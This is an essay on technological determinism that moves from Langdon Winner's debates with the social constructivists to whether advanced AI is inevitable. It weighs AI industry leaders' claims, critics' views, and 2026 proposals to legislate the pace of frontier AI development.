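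The argument from drift needs a different answer. According to the University of Missouri–St. Louis lecture notes *Technological Determinism*, Winner's early view was that people may control individual developments but not innovation as a whole. But a process that nobody controls need not be a necessary one. A traffic jam in a large city, for example, results from millions of decisions that could have gone differently, though no driver chose it. In 1977 Winner was mainly worried about the lack of control, and in 1998 he was denying that technological change is necessary. These views are compatible, and the best reading of him is probably that he held both.

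Winner ended the column by asking people to talk about "alternatives" and "choices", as if showing that events could have turned out differently also showed that somebody could have steered them. His own account of drift contradicts this. The reply that an outcome is necessary only under certain conditions also works only while people can refuse those conditions. A government that builds atom bombs because its enemy has them has not chosen very freely, and neither has a farmer who buys a machine because the neighbours' costs have fallen. Competition can make the conditions themselves necessary, and Winner's sentence does not account for that.

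### Winner and the social constructivists

Winner relied on historians and sociologists for his claim that inevitability had become laughable. Many of them were social constructivists, a school he had been quarrelling with for years, who explain a technology by the choices and conflicts of the social groups involved with it. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's standard example is the bicycle. Athletic young men in the 1870s admired the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many other people saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker deny that the modern bicycle won simply because it was better. In their view, the groups had to settle what a bicycle was for before anyone could say which design worked best.

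In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner found "obvious wisdom" in the advice to look behind a device for the social system that produced it. But he objected when scholars stopped there, as though the device itself made no difference.

He made the complaint in full in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993). He argued that constructivists explain in detail how a technology came about but show little interest in what it does to people afterwards. They follow the groups that took part in the design and tend to miss those with no voice in it, including people who were deliberately kept out. They also pay too little attention to deeper economic and cultural patterns, and they decline to judge whether the outcome was good. A study of this kind on the tomato harvester might cover the engineers, growers and canneries well but leave out the workers the machine replaced.

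Shaw Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, reports Winner's observation in "Where Technological Determinism Went" (2001) that much scholarship goes into discrediting determinism, and that questions about inevitability and imperatives are no longer fashionable. Winner thought that scholars who were so good at finding choices in the past had little to say about decisions still to be made.

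Winner could consistently cite these scholars in 1998, because he accepted their findings about how technologies originate and faulted them for neglecting the technologies' consequences. But he drew too strong a conclusion from those findings. Even a hundred case studies showing that individual designs had rivals would not rule out the large-scale convergence that Dafoe describes.

Constructivists have a fair reply to the charge that their work is politically empty. Anyone who wants to change a technology has to know that it could be different, and their case studies show that it could. Andrew Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* argues that because alternative designs exist and have different social effects, no technical imperative rules out a more democratic organisation of the economy. A technology's consequences need the same patient research as its origins, and constructivists can also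 say that Winner was too quick to infer politics from an object. The disputed story of the Long Island bridges is awkward for him here, and Joerges found a former student assistant using it to clinch an argument in a first journal article.

The reply is weaker on power, and some sympathetic scholars have accepted the point. Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* recommends constructivist studies to philosophers, yet starts its own critique from Winner's. Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) uses organisational sociology and political economy to explain how social structure affects design, and finds that scholars had done only a limited amount of such work nine years after Winner's essay.

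### Why determinism still needs studying

Sally Wyatt, who works in the same field as the constructivists, thinks they were wrong to suppose that refuting technological determinism would get rid of it. Her chapter *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) treats it as a belief that people still act on. In passages collected in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019), she says that scholars can't simply despair of its endurance and carry on with their subtler analyses, or dismiss it as false consciousness. The belief, she says, absolves people of responsibility for the technologies they make and use. In a longer extract on the blog for those interested in internet (2012), she adds that it lets them ridicule anyone who challenges the pace or direction of change.

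Her proposal would supply the evidence missing from Winner's account of self-fulfilling prophecy. Researchers could find out who holds the belief, where they got it and what they do differently as a result. Dotson (2015) does part of this work by asking how everyday experience leads citizens to think certain technologies are unavoidable.

Such research would also bear on the arguments for inevitability. Kelly remarks that every inventor he has known, whatever they say about determinism, hurries to publish or patent before somebody else does. He takes this as a sign that they know simultaneous invention is normal. The hurry must also be one reason inventions arrive so close together. Military competition works partly through similar beliefs, because a government that is sure its rival will build a weapon has a reason to build it first, and the rival, seeing this, then has a reason too. Sometimes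 the belief is correct, as Sakharov's testimony suggests it was in 1950. In the late 1950s, however, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States expanded its missile forces, although the gap turned out to be in America's favour.

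## Is advanced AI inevitable?

Much of today's talk of inevitability concerns advanced AI, meaning systems that match or surpass human experts in most kinds of work. Winner has published little about it. In his preface to the 2020 edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, he mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of debates where people had begun to notice that technical things have politics. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), G. Pascal Zachary, a historian who wants scholars to return to Winner's work, regrets Winner's "extended retreat from published debates." Other people have done most of the work of applying his arguments to AI.

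In a 2014 talk at Cooper Union in New York, Winner announced that "The Future has been cancelled", meaning the world of robots, rockets and shared prosperity that designers and advertisers had promised for much of the twentieth century. Some people still dreamed of a society full of robots, or of the "singularity", when machine intelligence is supposed to surpass human intelligence. He called these prophecies "pet schemes of isolated technophiles" who hoped for money from Silicon Valley's newly rich. They got a great deal of it, and in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), the writer and activist Cory Doctorow, a critic of the industry, puts the AI investment bubble at $1.4 trillion. Winner saw the motive clearly but badly underestimated the movement, even though he had warned that prophecies can bring about what they predict.

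In a 2020 interview, Winner suggested that people disconnect from an important technical system for a week or a month and see "what problems and possibilities come into view". He had assigned his students a one-week version. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who quotes the interview in *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), explains that this might be needed because people argue about whether to accept emerging technologies but take existing ones, such as cars and power plants, as given. AI is quickly moving from being debated to being taken as given.

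### Why AI leaders say it cannot be stopped

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* by writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, so the phrase, like Thurow's tectonic forces, presents technological change as something people can't stop. But Altman's reasons were practical ones, that AI was already making scientists more productive and that the money it earned was paying for more data centres to run better systems. He expected people to adapt, as he thinks they can to almost anything. But he also wanted the world to start discussing what limits AI should operate within, and there would be little point in that if everything were already settled.

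Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, has made a fuller argument. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the basic recipe is so simple that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. He added that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. The first point is Kelly's argument about simultaneous invention, and the second is Dafoe's about competition. Amodei saw one way to gain time, which was to deny those governments advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

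People outside the industry have similar doubts about how much anyone can do. Maria Alejandra Pinero De Plaza, who studies health equity in Australia, asks in *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) whether the greatest challenge of AI may be "our limited capacity to influence its trajectory".

Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable might mean only that somebody will build it eventually, that it will arrive within a few years, or that today's companies will build roughly what they are building now. The history of multiple invention, in which different people independently invent the same thing, supports the first claim fairly well and the other two hardly at all. But a town deciding whether to allow a data centre, or a hospital deciding what to automate, needs to know whether those other two are true.

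### What kind of AI

In *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, Williams (2026) uses Winner to deny that AI's present forms are inevitable. Williams also denies that AI itself is inevitable. The essay is a chapter of Fox and Cressman's *Arrangements of Power* (2026), a collection on Winner's legacy. Williams starts from how human-made things depend on one another. A dry-erase marker is of little use without a whiteboard, which in turn needs that kind of marker. The materials determine part of this arrangement, but only because people decided to make such boards and markers.

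Williams finds the same mixture in software that handles language. Word2Vec and GloVe, two well-known programs of the 2010s, gave each word a position in a mathematical space based on the words it tended to appear with. "Woman" landed near "nurse" and "secretary" and far from "president" and "CEO". These associations came from text that people had written, and developers choose such text partly by price. One popular source was the archive of more than 600,000 emails by 158 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed amid fraud. The emails were in the public domain and cost little or nothing to use, but they also contained slurs against Muslims and exchanges in which employees rated pictures of women. Williams says users can resist a design like this but will mostly do whatever it makes easiest.

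This is good evidence that people choose the form AI takes, since somebody chose the cheap text and could have paid for better text or corrected the results. It is much weaker evidence that AI itself was avoidable, because developers who had trained their language models on more carefully chosen text would still have built language models. Kelly, who thinks that an invention's form is open but its arrival is inevitable, could accept all of Williams's examples.

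Doctorow reaches a similar conclusion from finance. He argues that once a technology company has saturated its market, it stops growing and its share price falls steeply. That hurts executives, who are paid largely in shares and use them to buy other companies, so they need a new story about growth. The promise to replace workers is the biggest such story yet, and he says the bubble doubled in a year. His account explains the rush into AI without assuming that it was inevitable, and it would apply whether or not the systems work as advertised.

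But according to Salon, he also rejects a moratorium on AI. He would rather prosecute people who bomb hospitals, whether or not a computer advised them, and he thinks the important question is who the technology is used for and against. Winner spent much of his career arguing against separating a tool from its uses in this way.

### Warnings that open or close a choice

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a video called "AI could wipe out the working class", which warned that automation might destroy about 100 million jobs within ten years. Sanders began by saying that everybody agrees AI and robotics will transform the country, but that people disagree about what the effects will be and who will benefit. Zachary considers this determinist because it makes AI seem to arrive from outside society with nobody in charge of it. He wonders whether Sanders is a victim of "false consciousness",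 the Marxist term for ignorance of what really drives one's own thinking. He complains that even AI's critics ask only for guardrails instead of asking to design the motor.

The charge is partly fair. Sanders insisted that the outcome was not inevitable and proposed laws for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and for higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health insurance that does not depend on having a job. These measures gave his listeners plenty to vote for, but they would help people live with automation, not decide what companies automate. Two months later Sanders went further and called for a moratorium on new AI data centres, which is a choice about the development of AI itself, so false consciousness looks like the wrong diagnosis.

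Zachary is also hard on President Biden, whose farewell address in January 2025 warned that AI could create new threats to people's rights and way of life "unless safeguards are in place". In 1984, Winner had put the same kind of condition on his own warning about data banks. Such a condition is useful only if someone can still meet it, so it helps to ask who could act on a warning, and whether they could change what gets built or only how everyone else copes with it.

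Some warnings that call for action prompt the wrong kind. Zachary's example is the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939 and the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote. It said that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly within reach, that it could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Einstein advised the government to keep in touch with physicists and speed up experiments. Zachary holds that the letter started a race with Germany, even though Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. Einstein came to regret signing it.

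Technology and Society makes the letter sound more decisive than it was. Roosevelt first responded by setting up a small committee on uranium, and the huge programme came only after British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Still, Einstein told the president that there was a decision to make, rather than treating the outcome as inevitable, though the fear in his letter made one answer look much safer than the others. Anyone who warns today that China is about to win the race for AI may also be presenting a decision in a way that makes one answer look much safer.

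### What stopping would cost

The companies that develop AI could switch off their computers tomorrow. Amodei doubts that one company would achieve anything by stopping, and Doctorow's account of the bubble suggests why none would want to. If investors value a company for its promised growth, a long pause would frighten them. That pressure comes from investors rather than from the technology, and it may not last. In the Salon interview, Doctorow wants to pop the bubble soon because he expects the crash to be worse the longer the bubble grows. A crash would probably slow AI development, whatever the companies believed about the future.

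Amodei's argument about rivals is harder to dismiss, but his own exception weakens it. If denying advanced chips to authoritarian governments would gain time, those governments could not continue at full speed without them. They could try to make the chips themselves, but that takes know-how as well as money. Doctorow observes that a firm's workers and suppliers hold much of their know-how collectively, and that the United States learned how slowly it develops when it tried to revive its chip industry with the CHIPS Act.

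Following is also easier than leading, because a rival can study what the leaders publish and how their products behave. If the leaders paused, a rival that depends on this information would slow down too, but one that doesn't could catch up or overtake them. The kind of competition Dafoe describes does exist in AI, but some competitors depend on supplies that others can withhold.

### Does believing it make people give up?

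Winner's self-fulfilling prophecy depends on citizens giving up. The psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons tested something close to this in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), using traffic laws instead of technology. Participants read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some then learned that the lower limits would definitely come into force, and others that they probably would but that officials might still vote them down. Compared with a control group, people who thought the change was certain supported it more, while those who thought it could still be stopped supported it less.

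The speed-limit experiment fits Winner's argument surprisingly well, since a small remaining chance that the limit would be rejected was enough to turn acceptance into opposition. But a government can make a speed limit certain by passing a law, while an executive who calls AI inevitable is only predicting, and people may not believe the prediction. Another difference is that the experiment measured attitudes, whereas Winner was talking about whether people attend meetings, organise and vote.

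Opinion polls on AI do not settle the matter either. A Pew survey cited by Salon found that 16 per cent of Americans expected AI to be good for society, 40 per cent expected it to be bad, and 31 per cent expected it to be equally good and bad. These figures do not show whether people think they could change what happens, or whether those who think they could do more about it than those who don't.

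Winner has offered more than one explanation of passivity. In a 2014 talk he asked why there weren't "masses of people in the streets" over climate change and inequality. He guessed that people had lost the bright technological future they grew up with and had not got used to the loss. He also described how films, video games and smartphones supply fantasies of power to people who have little of it. Neither explanation requires anyone to believe that technology is unstoppable. Zachary reports another from the philosopher Carl Mitcham, an "ignoring paradigm" in which people hear so many warnings that they go numb. A researcher who found that citizens were passive about AI would still have to work out which of these was responsible.

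### Setting the pace

Some of the people most convinced that AI is advancing quickly have tried to influence its pace. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They evidently expected AI development to speed up and believed that governments could affect how fast it went.

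Amodei then called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In January he had called substantial slowing untenable. His position changed only partly, because in January he already wanted to use a lead over rivals to build more carefully, and he still opposes a general pause. But an outside reader who thought the January essay had settled the question would have dismissed a slowdown as hopeless, and eight months later Amodei proposed one.

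In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require the leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei is still steering AI development, but he now wants a law governing its pace.

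Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they benefit it instead. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, though a rule that suits Anthropic could still be a good one. The suspicion applies less well to the waiting period, which would most restrict whoever had the strongest model.

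Winner shared the distrust of promoters, but his remedy was to bring in the public. Amodei's measures would give the work to companies, expert evaluators and government officials. Most citizens would have a say only through the people they elect.
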